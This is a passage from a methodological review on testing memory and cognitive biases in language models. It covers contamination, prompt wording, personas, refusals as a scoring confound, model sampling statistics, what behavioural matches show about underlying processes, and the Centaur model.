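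Researchers can also measure directly what a model has memorised. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires. The researchers removed the most informative word from each item, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the models to supply it. The models succeeded 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time. The better models could also choose answers to produce a requested personality score. GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.1 points, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

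Some of their measures are weaker evidence of memorisation than others. The models matched items to the traits they measure almost perfectly, but someone who had never seen the questionnaire could probably guess that "reserved" has to do with extraversion.

The missing-word test could be adapted to DRM lists. A researcher would remove one word from a published list and ask the model for it, then do the same with new lists whose words are just as closely related. The new lists are needed because a model might guess "pillow" from "bed" and "rest" without having memorised the list. Only a higher success rate on the published lists would suggest memorisation. With a fully open model, a researcher can also search the training text, as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends for people who use models to rate words.

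Unlike an anchoring question, which can be about an imaginary commodity, a new DRM list has to use real words, because the error depends on associations learned beforehand. The words have to be associated with a lure that no published list uses. New lists also have to be tested on people, since even published lists produce very different rates of false recognition. Otherwise, a model might accept fewer of the new lures simply because the new lists are weaker.

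Contamination could push the results in either direction. A model trained on text about DRM experiments might accept "sleep" because the text describes people doing so, or reject it because the text identifies it as the trick word. Contamination could therefore partly explain why larger models make few errors on DRM lists, though their direct access to the list is enough to explain it.

Other memory tests are easier to fill with new material. Digit span and n-back can use random sequences that have never appeared anywhere, and fan experiments can use invented people and places. A researcher could replace the story about Montse and Jordi with a dozen new stories that have different characters and facts, which would also show whether the result depends on one story.

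### Knowing how an experiment is supposed to turn out

New materials can't remove what a model has learned about how such experiments work in general. A model that has never seen a particular word list may still have learned that people falsely recognise related words. Bose calls this an abstract script and admits that it could explain why framing effects grew stronger with invented scenarios.

Models can make good predictions about experiments they have not read about. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of different Americans and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. The two were strongly correlated, even for studies that were not published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 also overestimated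 the size of the effects, as we might expect from a model acting out what an experiment is supposed to show.

Shaki and colleagues give a reason to think such knowledge doesn't explain everything. They found several human-like effects in GPT-3, including priming, in which a word is easier to recognise after a related one. Published papers describe priming as a difference in response times. To reproduce it from what it had read, GPT-3 would have had to turn that difference into a higher probability for the word "yes" in an unfamiliar format, which they consider absurd. The argument is strongest for effects that appear only in probabilities. It is weaker for DRM errors and omissions from a story, where the model can produce the published result by saying what a person would say, and weaker still for today's more capable models.

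### Hints in the wording

An experimenter can give away the expected answer without naming the experiment. One simulation of how fake news spreads instructed its agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. When *The PIMMUR Principles* removed this instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. The paper then changed five words in each version of the prompt to test whether any small edit would have the same effect. These edits shifted the results slightly, but the gap between the two versions remained.

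The layout of a prompt can determine whether an effect appears. Shaki and colleagues tested priming by showing GPT-3 a word and then asking whether a string of spaced-out letters could form a word. When the prompt included a sentence saying that the first word was a word, GPT-3's confidence in the right answer for four-letter words was .76 after a related word and .56 after an unrelated one. When the first word stood alone on its own line, confidence was lower after a related word (.74) than after an unrelated one (.79). Either prompt would have seemed a reasonable adaptation of the human experiment.

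Rewording can also expose answers that depend on a famous text. The trolley problem asks whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In *R.U.Psycho* (2025), most models' answers to the classic version were inconsistent with their answers to an equivalent one set in the skies.

A memory test should therefore use several wordings and report the result for each. In story recall, "write down everything you remember", "reproduce the text as fully as possible" and "list every fact in the story" all ask for complete recall. If the model omits facts tied to a "no" under only one of these wordings, the cause is more likely to be how it interprets that request than a general effect of negation. But paraphrases can share a hint. Ten versions of "don't worry if you forget some details" would give a consistent result while still encouraging the model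 to leave things out.

### Personas and refusals

Personas can hide the effect a researcher wants to measure. In an experiment by Bose, a scripted partner either did or didn't do the model a favour before asking for something costly. With the agreeable persona, the model always agreed, whether or not it had received the favour. With the disagreeable persona, it almost never agreed. Only the runs without a persona could have shown an effect of the favour, and their results were inconsistent.

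The personas nearly described the behaviour that Bose was measuring. A model that "values group harmony highly" may conform because it is following that description. The disagreeable persona reversed the framing effect, from 0.62 to −0.32 on the textbook scenario. In a memory test, telling a model that it is elderly or easily distracted would raise the same problem, as would the prompts for human-like forgetting. A researcher who needs a persona could give the model a name and an occupation without mentioning memory, and compare the results with those from a prompt without a persona.

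Refusals were the main finding of the minimal-group experiment. On the textbook version with the label, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between the groups 23.8% of the time without a persona, but 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one. The label made refusals more common for the groups based on painters and less common for the invented groups, which were based on a coin flip. Perhaps the label made it clear that the task with the invented groups was a harmless exercise.

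Bose nearly missed this result because the software had counted refusals as unreadable answers. It searched for words such as "can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model used a curly one.

If the model refuses more often in one condition than in another, the remaining answers can't be compared fairly. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about lures and answers 80 of them, saying "old" to 16. It accepted 20% of the lures it answered about, but depending on how it would have answered the other 20 questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 36%. Refusals are probably rare with ordinary word lists, but may be more common when the words concern violence or drugs, or when the task is to reproduce a long published story. A model might also reply that it has no memory and can't say whether it has seen a word. Researchers should count such replies separately for each condition, because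 scoring them as "new" would make the model look more accurate on lures than it is.

### Answer order and labels

Some models very strongly prefer the first option. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models opinion questions with several options. The models chose the first option 77–79% of the time, compared with the 36.8% expected by chance.

In a recognition test, a preference for one answer letter can look like false memory. Suppose that without this preference, a model's log-odds for "old" would be −0.5 for the lure "sleep" and −6 for an unrelated word, so it would reject both. If "old" is always answer A and the model's preference for A adds 1 to each score, the scores rise to 0.5 and −5. The model now accepts the lure but still rejects the unrelated word, which is the DRM pattern.

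The model came closer to accepting the lure than the unrelated word, so the effect isn't purely an artefact. But whether the model made an error depended on the answer labels. If A means "old" in half the runs and "new" in the other half, the model's preference for one label cancels out of the average score, and comparing the two halves shows how large that preference is.

### Do instructions to avoid a bias work?

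Researchers also change the prompt to try to remove a bias. The results so far depend on the bias and the model. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that prompting models to make rational decisions reduced their biases in economic and financial tasks. But Jhang cites research in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite instructions to ignore the anchor.

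Huang and colleagues found that debiasing prompts made choices much less dependent on the order of the options, improving a 0-to-1 score by about 0.4, but lowered accuracy on judgement tasks such as anchoring and sunk cost by 4.4 points. They calculated both changes by comparing a neutral prompt with a biased one, so part of the improvement may reflect how strongly the biased prompt had pushed the models towards the first option.

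More specific instructions may work better than general ones. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), giving models more room to reason did not reduce anchoring, but asking them to restate the anchor before answering reduced it on all five items. The reduction was not statistically significant, and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3. Five items are too few for this kind of test to reach significance, since all five would change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes asking the model that question after it answers, on the theory that models contain information about many biases but use it only when prompted.

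To find out whether an instruction works, a researcher needs to run the same task without it. Jhang's design for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, includes this control. The model estimates the probability of an outcome either before or after learning what happened. Some of the prompts that reveal the outcome also ask the model to set it aside, and others don't. The difference between the estimates from these two groups of prompts is the effect of the request.

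A DRM test could compare a prompt without a warning, a prompt with a warning about related words, and a prompt with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The irrelevant sentence would show whether any extra text changes the answers. A detailed warning reveals what the experiment is about, so it can't be part of a blind prompt. If the warning eliminated the errors, the model must already have been able to tell the lures from the studied words. The model would also differ from people, who still make some of these errors after a warning, even if both had the same error rate without one.

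## Why do models disagree, and how many must be tested?

Two models can give different results on the same prompt. Capuano and colleagues found a significant effect of answering "no" in only one of their three models, and Gemma 2 9B accepted a fifth of the critical lures in a test where the 27B version accepted none. Prompt controls can show what drives one model's answers, but not whether other models would answer the same way. Whether a researcher can generalize to other models depends on why models differ and how many the researcher has tested.

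### Eight judgement biases in 45 models

One of the largest comparisons of models concerns judgement rather than memory. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, including anchoring and framing. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios with gaps for details such as jobs and numbers. They filled the gaps in each scenario 25 ways and wrote every question at five levels of detail. Twenty of the models answered at several temperatures, which brought the total to more than 2.8 million answers.

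One example is a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as framing bias, because 17% of that surgeon's patients die. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. These figures are shares of answers rather than differences between two conditions, so they can include errors with other causes. A very small model may choose the wrong surgeon because it can't subtract 83 from 100, and a model that guesses will often choose the biased option.

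Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 30.6% at 32 billion, and the 72-billion model did no better. Knipper and colleagues credit size with reducing bias by up to 39.5%, but that number is exactly the gap between the smallest Qwen model's 57.3% and the 17.8% of a reasoning model from another company.

More detailed prompts lowered the average from 39.0% to 34.5%, but the effect depended on the bias. Availability bias (judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind) fell from 27.8% to 12.9%. Overattribution (blaming people's character for behaviour that their situation might explain) rose from 33.3% to 47.7% when the prompt listed the steps to take.

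An average can also hide large differences. Four of the models started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama and differ in their later training:

| Model | Framing | Overattribution | Average of all eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.0% | 17.2% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 16.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B version) | 28.3% | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Cogito v1 70B | 21.2% | 53.5% | 25.6% |

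Later training made a difference, although the last column alone suggests otherwise. Cogito showed about half as much framing bias as Llama 3.1 and three times as much overattribution.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 judgement biases in 20 models and found each bias in at least some of them. Finding a bias in one model is therefore weak evidence of how common the bias is.

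### Does size explain differences in memory?

Two memory studies cover as many models. Hou and colleagues tested 54, and Chattaraj and Raj also tested 54 but got complete data from only 39. Neither study has close to 220 scenarios for eight biases, and Chattaraj and Raj used a single task.

The evidence on size is mixed even for that task. Wang and Sun found that larger models were significantly better at reporting the latest value in a stream of updates (30 models, p = .005). Size and context length together explained 26% of the differences between models. In Chattaraj and Raj's 39 models, size explained 6% of the differences on this test, which was not significant (p = .14), but 49% when the models had to report the first value.

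Chattaraj and Raj point out that their sample had more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The total parameter count may overstate what such models can do. Wang and Sun likewise found that these models did no better than ordinary ones of similar total size, and often did worse.

The two studies may not conflict. Explaining 6% of the differences corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, and with 39 models its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.52. That interval includes both zero and Wang and Sun's figure, which corresponds to about 0.51, so even 39 models are too few to distinguish a fairly strong effect of size from none.

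Larger models aren't always more or less human-like than smaller ones. Hou and colleagues found that the tendency to accept n-back lures was closely tied to model size, but larger models were not consistently closer to people. In economic tasks, Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models had more human-like preferences but often more rational beliefs.

### Training and reasoning

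A model's developer can matter more than its size. In Chattaraj and Raj's test of the latest value, all seven Claude models scored higher than all 32 models from other companies. The researchers estimate that these seven range from 10 to 300 billion parameters. They averaged 136 out of 188, compared with 56 for the ten Llama models. The way Anthropic builds its models presumably helps, but outsiders can't tell whether the cause is the training data, the later training or the network's design.

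Experiments that train models from scratch can separate these causes. Salvatore and colleagues did this for position effects and found that both the training task and the type of network mattered.

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the 500-word test by Bajaj and colleagues, the peak at the next word was far higher in Mistral after instruction tuning and far lower in Gemma. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared social bias in 30 models and found that instruction tuning mainly made them decline to choose. A similar change in a memory test would affect which answers the researcher could score.

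Reasoning before answering also has mixed effects. The six reasoning models Chattaraj and Raj tested scored higher than the other models on first values (an average of 178, compared with 150) but lower on latest values (55, compared with 91). Five of the six came from OpenAI, but OpenAI's other models averaged 94 on latest values, so the developer alone doesn't explain the low scores. In the judgement study, the Qwen reasoning model QwQ-32B gave biased answers 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for Qwen2.5-32B.

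### When the same model gives different results

A model's name doesn't fully specify what the researcher tested. The company running the model chooses settings, such as how much to compress the weights, and may add hidden instructions. De Langis and colleagues used a compressed Llama 3.1 70B, which is one possible reason it scored lower on n-back than in Hu and Lewis's experiment.

Chattaraj and Raj's scores allow a rough check on this, because two pairs of the models they tested apparently have the same language weights. Meta made Llama 3.2 90B by adding image processing to Llama 3.1 70B, and made Llama 3.2 11B from Llama 3.1 8B in the same way. The first pair has identical scores on both tests, but the second pair's scores differ by about 10 points on each test, with each model scoring higher on one of them. Different random word sequences, provider settings or both could be responsible.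 A 10-point difference between two unrelated models is therefore hard to interpret.

Companies can also update a model without changing its name. Acerbi and Stubbersfield recorded the date of their ChatGPT version, but nobody can rerun it once OpenAI has withdrawn it. Wang and colleagues recorded the random seeds and settings for their memory tests so that others could repeat them. But they ran the models through outside services, and a provider can change a model even if the seed and settings stay the same. No memory study seems to have tested the same model name before and after an update, so the size of this problem is unknown. Researchers can avoid the problem by downloading an open model and keeping the file.

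### What is a run a sample of?

A hundred runs of one model all use the same weights, so they show only how consistently that model behaves with that prompt. They don't provide evidence about models in general, whereas testing a hundred volunteers provides some evidence about people in general because each has a different memory.

At a temperature of zero, 100 runs with the same prompt may give the same answer 100 times, so a confidence interval that treats them as separate observations is meaningless. Small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can occasionally change an answer, but those differences aren't a sample of anything useful.

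Chattaraj and Raj used a temperature of zero but gave the model a new random sequence of words in every session, so their sessions show how results vary with the material. With 200 or more values per category, accuracy for the latest value tended to be either above 85% or below 5%. A model that alternated evenly between the two would average about 45%, a score it might not get in any session.

Bose had a related problem in PsyAgentBench when testing the false-consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's preferences. In each run, the model stated a preference and estimated how many others shared it, and Bose compared the estimate with the actual share among the runs. But one model's answers vary far less between runs than people's answers vary from person to person. If the model chose tea in 80 of 100 runs and estimated 65% each time, it would seem to underestimate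 agreement by 15 points. Bose found underestimates of 3.8 to 18.5 points in every condition, the reverse of the human effect.

Bose calls this "population collapse" because the group that should have contained many individuals was one model repeated. Bose treats the result as an artefact and recommends comparing the estimates with a separate reference group.

Memory studies can have the same problem when they report standardised effect sizes, which divide a difference by the variation between subjects. Suppose answering "no" lowers recall by 2 percentage points in both people and a model. If the standard deviation is 10 points across people and 1 point across the model's runs, the effect size is 0.2 for people and 2.0 for the model. The model's effect looks ten times as large only because its scores vary less from run to run.

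### How much do extra runs add?

Statisticians use the design effect to calculate how much information a sample contains when some observations resemble each other:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per model, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between models. If ρ is 0, runs of the same model are no more alike than runs of different models, and if ρ is 1, all runs of a model give the same score.

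Suppose a researcher runs three models 100 times each and ρ is 0.5. The denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and 300 divided by 50.5 is about 5.9. For a claim about models in general, the 300 runs give about as much information as one run from each of six models.

| Models | Runs per model | Total runs | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6.0 |
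| 30 | 10 | 300 | 54.5 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

Increasing the original 300 runs to 3,000 on the same three models adds almost nothing, but spreading the 300 runs over 30 models adds a great deal.

Even six is too high, because the researcher has only three models from which to estimate how much models differ. In Chattaraj and Raj's study, the 39 models scored an average of 69.5 points higher for first values than for latest ones, with a standard deviation of about 40. A typical random sample of three of these models would give a 95% confidence interval of about 100 points on either side of its average, which would include zero even though all 39 models show the effect.

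Models from the same developer can resemble each other, as runs do. Based on the published scores for the latest value, ρ for these models is also about 0.5. The 39 models come from seven developers, an average of 5.6 each, so the formula gives about 12 effective models. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI and Meta together account for more than half of the 39.

Ignoring this kind of overlap can make a weak relationship look significant. Knipper and colleagues report that model size had a significant effect on representativeness bias, which includes stereotyping people by their clothes (p = .018). But their published statistics imply that the tests of size used roughly 500 to 2,500 data points per bias, from 45 models. When each of the 39 open models is counted once, using its average score, the correlation with size is 0.22 (p ≈ .17).

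### Items and wordings are samples too

Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, explains the difference between statistical and systematic uncertainty with a ruler. Measuring the side of a cube several times shows the statistical uncertainty, but not whether the ruler is accurate. Seryakov once bought two rulers whose centimetres were different lengths. In a test of a language model, the prompt is like the ruler. Running one wording a thousand times measures its result very precisely, but another wording may give a different result.

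In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (*Electronics*), Pagliaro (2026) tested eight models for eleven judgement biases. Each test paired a control prompt with one designed to produce the bias, and Pagliaro used several versions of the prompts. For most biases, the choice of version contributed more uncertainty than the random variation between answers.

Many of the effects were large enough to matter but were not significant in a conservative test that compared results across prompt versions. They were significant in an analysis of individual answers. The first test can easily miss a real effect because it has few versions to compare. The second uses far more data, but it can overstate the evidence if it doesn't allow the size of the bias to vary between versions.

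The layout of the test material also affects the results. When Wang and Sun mixed updates to different categories, accuracy fell gradually as outdated values accumulated. When they finished one category's updates before starting the next, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain point, then dropped to near zero. Someone who used only one layout would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how models fail in general.

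A mixed-effects model is a statistical analysis that can handle all these sources of variation at once. It treats a factor as fixed if the conclusion concerns only the cases tested, such as "yes" and "no" answers. It treats a factor as random if the cases stand for a larger set, as models, stories and wordings usually do. In its simplest form, it describes the size of a bias like this:

bias in one test = average bias + deviation for this model + deviation for this item + deviation for this wording + random noise

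The analysis has to let both the overall error rate and the effect of answering "no" vary between models. One model may forget 10% of facts and another 2%, and answering "no" might add 4 percentage points to the first model's error rate and nothing to the second's. If only the overall error rate can vary, the analysis assumes that the bias is equally strong in every model.

If the deviations are independent, the uncertainty of the average bias is:

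(standard error)² = σ²_models / M + σ²_items / I + σ²_wordings / W + σ²_noise / N

M, I and W are the numbers of models, items and wordings, N is the number of pairs of answers, and each σ is a standard deviation. Suppose that the bias varies by 4 percentage points between models, 6 between items and 3 between wordings, and that the noise in one pair is 40 points. Here are two ways to collect 3,000 pairs:

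| Models | Items | Wordings | Repeats of each combination | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 4.3 points |
| 12 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 2.3 points |

The second plan would usually detect a bias of 5 points, or at least come close, and the first usually wouldn't. With only one wording, the first researcher also couldn't estimate how much wording matters, and the software would report too small a standard error. Three models are too few to reliably estimate how much models vary, so it is often better to treat them as fixed and report each one separately.

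### How far can a conclusion reach?

Researchers with a small sample can still draw a useful conclusion if they limit its scope. Seryakov recommends doing this when a result might change under other conditions.

| What the researcher tested | What the result can support |
|---|---|
| One model version, one set of items, one wording, many runs | How this version behaves in this exact test |
| One version, many items and wordings | How this version behaves in this kind of task |
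| Several sizes and versions from one family, many items and wordings | How this family tends to behave |
| Many models from different developers, many items and wordings | How language models of that period tend to behave |

By this standard, Cao and colleagues' results apply only to the three models they tested. A hundred runs of GPT-4o-mini on one story about Montse and Jordi belong in the first row.

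The number of models needed depends on the claim. One counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that all models have a bias, provided that the test could have detected it. Showing that most models have it takes many more. If three independently chosen models all show an effect, the lower limit on the share of models that have it is only 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74%, and it takes 29 out of 29 to reach 90%. Chattaraj and Raj's 39 out of 39 would give a lower limit of 93% if the models were independent, but about 78% if they are equivalent to only 12 independent models.

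These calculations also assume a random sample, but researchers test the models they can access and afford, and new models soon replace those. Claude 4.5 Opus already had a gap of only 8 points between first and latest values, so a newer model could well not show the pattern that held in all 39.

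## What does a human-like result show about how the model works?

If dozens of unrelated models showed the same human-like effect, we still wouldn't know what causes it. Gemma 2 9B accepted some critical lures, for example, so it is tempting to conclude that "bed" and "rest" activate "sleep" inside the model, as they may do in people. The argument goes like this:

1. In people, process P produces effect E.
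2. The model shows effect E.
3. Therefore, the model has process P.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because E could have other causes even if the first step is true. Rain makes a street wet, but so does a burst pipe. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent.

If a neural network works the way people do, its output should match human data, but a match doesn't prove that it works that way. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find that researchers who compare neural networks with the brain often write as if it did. They compare this to two clocks that look identical from the outside, one clockwork and one digital. Both show the right time, but you can't learn about the gears in one by opening the other.

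### Different memories, same behaviour

John Anderson, who discovered the fan effect, also proved that very different kinds of memory can produce the same behaviour. His 1978 paper, *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, responded to a dispute about whether people store images as something like pictures or as abstract statements about what the pictures show.

In one of the examples, people see a tilted letter, such as R, and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. They might rotate a mental picture in small steps until it is upright, which would take longer for larger tilts. Or they might store the letter as a list of lines with a number for its orientation, and change that number in small steps. Both methods give the same answers after the same number of steps.

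The general proof uses a function f that translates every state of the first memory into a state of the second. It must have an inverse, f⁻¹, that translates back without losing any distinctions. If the first memory applies an operation T, the second can imitate it with:

T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

The second memory translates its state back, applies T, and translates the result forward. If it works fast enough, it can also match the first memory's response times. This would be a clumsy way to build a memory, but the proof only requires that an imitation exist. A simpler imitation often exists, as with the tilted letter.

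Hayes-Roth (1978) replied the same year in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, arguing that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions, partly because it assumes that an invertible function connects the rival theories. This is a serious objection when the theorem is applied to theories of memory. For example, people keep the exact words of a list under one theory, but only its meaning under another. No function can recover the words from the meaning, so the proof doesn't cover that pair, and behaviour may well distinguish them.

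Anderson didn't conclude that experiments are useless. Many models make different predictions, and a result that disproves one also disproves every model equivalent to it.

*Why are Formal Models Useful in Psychology?* (Hintzman, 1990) collects cases in which psychologists took a result as evidence of a particular process until a mathematical model showed that another process could produce it. For example, people who have learned to sort items into categories can classify a category's most typical example, which they have never seen, better than the examples they studied. Hintzman once accepted the usual explanation that people store a separate average of the category, but a simple model that stores only the studied examples produces the same result.

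Another case is the misinformation effect. It can occur without any harm to the original memory, although it seemed to show that a misleading account damages that memory or blocks access to it. In an invented example, 40 out of 100 witnesses remember a stop sign and the other 60 guess between "stop" and "yield", so 70 answer correctly. Another 100 witnesses remember the stop sign equally well but have also read about a yield sign. Of the 60 who have forgotten the stop sign, 30 remember reading "yield" and choose it, and the other 30 guess. Only 55 answer correctly, although the misleading account hasn't harmed anyone's memory of the stop sign.

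### Four explanations for a match

If a model and a person show the same memory effect, there are at least four possible reasons.

The model may have learned the pattern from the habits of human writers, as Janik suggested for the U-shaped recall curve. This could happen even if its training data didn't describe any experiments.

People and models may also have adapted to the same problem. According to the rational analysis of memory, which Anderson helped develop, human memory is good at predicting which information a person will need next. A name you heard this morning is more likely to come up today than one you last heard a year ago, so it makes sense for the recent name to be easier to recall. In this theory, a memory's activation represents the logarithm of the odds that the person will need it.

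The fan effect follows from the probability that each fact will be needed. If you know three facts about a lawyer and need each equally often, the probability of needing any particular one when you hear about the lawyer is 1/3. The natural logarithm of 1/3 is −1.10, and the ACT-R formula subtracts the same 1.10 for a fan of 3. Responding more weakly to each fact is therefore a sensible way to handle an ambiguous cue rather than a defect.

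Cao and colleagues point out that language models have a similar goal, since they are trained to predict the next token from the text so far. A model might then resemble a person in the way a dolphin resembles a shark. Dolphins and sharks have similar shapes because both have to swim fast.

A third possibility is that people and models both retrieve information by similarity. Cao and colleagues cite a proof that attention is mathematically the same as one step of a modern Hopfield network, a type of associative memory. In global-matching theories, human recognition also depends on similarity. This is the only one of the four explanations in which people and models share a process, and it describes that process very abstractly.

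Finally, the test itself may have produced the pattern through its wording, answer labels or scoring.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model learned the pattern from human writing | The effect disappears in models trained on sequences that no person wrote |
| Both adapted to the same problem | The effect changes with how often and how soon information recurs in the training data, even if the data are artificial |
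| Both retrieve by similarity | The effect grows as test items overlap more with studied items, even if all the items are invented |
| The test produced the pattern | The effect disappears when the wording, labels or scoring change but the study material stays the same |

Salvatore and colleagues found a recency effect in models trained on random nouns. This result fits adaptation, and the effect arose without any human writing. In the long fan experiment, false alarms rose even with invented names, as retrieval by similarity predicts, but the list also grew longer, which could also explain the rise.

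The hybrid models correctly rejected "sleep" when using attention alone, which is evidence against a simple version of the similarity explanation. Similarity may still contribute when a model has only a compressed summary of the list.

Human writing reflects what people need to know and when, so a model trained on it could learn a human-like memory bias by imitating people, by adapting to how often and when information recurs, or both. Researchers can separate these explanations by training models on artificial data, where they can change how often information recurs without involving human writers.

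### How much can behaviour show?

Affirming the consequent is an error in deductive logic, but evidence can make a conclusion more probable without proving it. Bayes' rule describes how much:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the process is shared / probability of the result if it isn't)

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that people and a model share some process. The probabilities in this table are invented to illustrate why some results matter much more than others.

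| Result | Probability if shared | Probability if not shared | New chance that the process is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model shows one common effect | .90 | .60 | 27% |
| The effect grows along the same curve as in people | .50 | .05 | 71% |
| No effect in a sensitive test | .10 | .40 | 6% |
| No effect when scores are near the ceiling | .80 | .90 | 18% |

One common effect is weak evidence that a model uses a human-like memory process, because many systems without that process would show the effect too. Three such effects would raise the chance that the model uses it to 46%, but only if the effects were independent.

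A graded curve is more informative because it can differ from human data in more ways. Cao and colleagues compare their fan results with two human experiments. In one, people's false alarms rose from .09 at a fan of 1 to .22 at a fan of 4, and their hit rate showed no consistent decline. The model showed the same pattern. In the other, false alarms rose from .03 to .07 between fans of 1 and 2, but hits also fell, from .98 to .90. The model's rise in false alarms therefore matches both experiments, but its steady hit rate matches only the first. The model's curve also continues to a fan of 20, far beyond the human data.

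This gap allows a new prediction. If the resemblance is real, people's false alarms should keep rising well beyond a fan of 4, and an experiment with volunteers could test this. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) defend neural networks as models of human vision partly because the networks perform the task and so make testable predictions for any input, which most psychological theories can't do.

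Researchers also have to treat failures the same way as successes. Guest and Martin give the example of image-recognition networks that label a picture of a panda as a gibbon after changes that people can't see. If matching human data showed that a network works like a person, this failure should show that it doesn't. But researchers usually conclude that the network needs changes to its training or design.

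Memory research carries a similar risk. A researcher who takes a false recognition rate of 20% as a sign of human-like memory can't simply dismiss another model's rate of zero as a ceiling effect. The researcher needs to establish how likely the test was to reveal false recognition if the process was there, as the last two rows of the table show.

### Predicting what people will remember

A model can predict a memory effect in people without showing the effect itself, just as a teacher may know which parts of a lesson the class will forget and still remember the whole lesson.

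Ulakçı, Göbel and Huff (2025), in *Towards a psychology of machines*, tested this kind of prediction with garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each one followed either a sentence that fitted it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or one that didn't ("Bill likes to play golf"). GPT-4 rated, from 1 to 10, how related the two sentences were and how memorable the second one was. The researchers collected 100 responses for each of 45 sentences in each context, then repeated the test with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

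Next, 85 people read 22 of the sentence pairs and rated how related the two sentences in each pair were. They then took a surprise recognition test with the 22 garden-path sentences they had read and 22 new ones, without the context sentences. Both models had rated the garden-path sentences as more memorable after a fitting context, and people also recognised them better after one (a higher d′).

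The researchers also expected relatedness to matter more in the unfitting context, where readers have few other cues to help them remember the sentence. They found this in people, and GPT-4's relatedness ratings were also more closely tied to its memorability ratings in that context.

This second result is weaker evidence than the first. The human analysis compares a rating with performance on a memory test, whereas the GPT-4 analysis compares two ratings by the same model. GPT-4 may give a pair of sentences similar scores on both questions. The reported analyses don't test whether the individual sentences GPT-4 rated most memorable were the ones people remembered best, and the general rule that context helps could be enough to predict the main difference.

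In PeerJ's *Review History* (2025), one reviewer called the first draft's conclusions premature because the results showed only "a certain degree of correlation" with human performance. After the first revision, another was still unsure which theoretical question the study answered. The draft referred to ChatGPT's "accurate predictions" of human memory, while the published version says that the models can "approximate" it. Ulakçı and colleagues state that the models have no human-like memory system. GPT-4 never studied a list or took a recognition test, so the study provides no evidence that GPT-4 itself has the effect.

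### Centaur

Centaur is a much larger attempt to predict human behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. They trained these only to predict people's responses, not the surrounding instructions.

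The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where they could compare them. They also tested it on a familiar decision task with a new cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) and on a game with three slot machines, a number that never appeared in the training data. The table converts their scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made.

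| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Psych-101 includes memory tasks such as digit span and n-back. In the n-back transcripts, Centaur reads the letters and the person's key presses so far, then predicts the next key. All the letters are still in its context window, so if it correctly predicts that someone will miss a match, it does so because it has learned when people tend to press the wrong key, not because it has lost the letter.

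Reading a person's earlier answers also makes it easier for Centaur to predict the next one. A stricter test is to have the model complete the whole experiment using only its own earlier answers. Binz and colleagues did this with three tasks, and the results resembled human behaviour, but none was a memory task. Centaur's predictions therefore don't show that it would make human-like memory errors as a participant.

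### The dispute over Centaur

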